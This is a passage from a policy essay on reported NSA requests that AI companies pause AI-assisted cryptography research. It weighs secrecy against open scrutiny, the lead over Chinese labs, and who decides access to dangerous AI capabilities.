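The NSA also wanted to slow the research itself. Two unnamed sources in a Reuters story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the agency's request. They said Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. VandeHei (2026) confirmed the request in Axios' *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement.

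The companies had been talking to the government since the summer, according to VandeHei. They had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it.

The NSA was also considering permanent rules under which people in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the export and use of strong encryption. Brundage and colleagues had cited those controls as a warning and hoped that governments would not impose similar ones on AI.

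OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepted secrecy about findings but not limits on research. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) supported careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use, particularly when people need time to fix them. But people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If researchers stop trying, a weakness can remain until an enemy finds it. She also doubted that anyone could keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few companies.

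Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as Fortune disclosed beside the article, so she benefits when people trust encryption. Her argument doesn't depend on this financial interest, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited the argument in their statement. But it leaves out the officials' fear of theft. Spies can steal a finding that a company keeps secret, a risk that doesn't exist if nobody makes the finding.

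Whether a pause helps depends on how far behind other countries are. One of Reuters' sources put Anthropic's loss at nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories can find the same weaknesses 90 days later, a pause delays theft by about three months at best, while replacing the encryption takes much longer, so the companies would do better to continue and warn defenders. A pause makes more sense if Chinese laboratories could find the weaknesses only by using stolen work. The 90-day estimate may understate the value of a pause, because closed laboratories' unreleased models are probably further ahead than that.

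### Who chooses, and for how long

| Case | What outsiders can't get | Who decides on access | When the limits might end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Some of the data and code | IBBIS and its expert committee | When IBBIS considers the material safe to release |
| Mythos models | A leading model without Fable's safeguards | Anthropic | No date, though a safeguarded version followed after nine weeks |
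| Encryption | The affected methods and how to attack them | The companies, in consultation with the US government | No date, though much of the danger should pass as organisations change their encryption |

Brundage and colleagues had left open who would count as trustworthy, and each case also raises the question of who checks the people making that choice. IBBIS comes closest to an independent referee, but it helped with the study. Anthropic chose large companies whose software billions of people use, which is easy to defend. But two of them, Amazon and Google, had invested heavily in Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell whether that influenced the choice.

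The NSA has the most serious conflict of interest. Part of its job is to read other people's messages, so it may want to keep using a weakness that everyone else would want to fix. The US government has a formal process for weighing secrecy against public safety, but Soghoian thinks it is biased. He also asked whether the NSA had known about these weaknesses before the companies found them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that.

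VandeHei compared the NSA's wider role in checking unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them, but he approved of how it had handled encryption. The NSA is probably the only agency with enough skilled people to test such models, but many cryptographers distrust it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also can't control how long their restrictions stay useful. In October, Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months in hacking, which would put the open model GLM-5.3 near the closed models of March or April, when Mythos Preview came out. Glasswing may therefore have given its partners a lead of about half a year before criminals could download something broadly comparable.

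During those months, defenders outside the project had to rely on its members. A small company that makes dental booking software would have benefited whenever a partner repaired open-source code the company used, but nobody would have checked the company's own code. Repairs can even endanger organisations that are slow to install them. GLM-5.3 has turned public repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks, so every fix a partner makes to open-source code may show attackers how to break into computers that haven't been updated.

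In cryptography, foreign researchers may lose the most. One of Reuters' sources said that the US government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work, so that they could no longer read it. Under the proposed rules, American AI companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or give the work to American staff. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Cryptographers who already know the secret findings risk losing access to further information if they speak publicly. This gives them a strong reason to stay quiet, even though they are the people best able to tell a hospital which systems to replace first.
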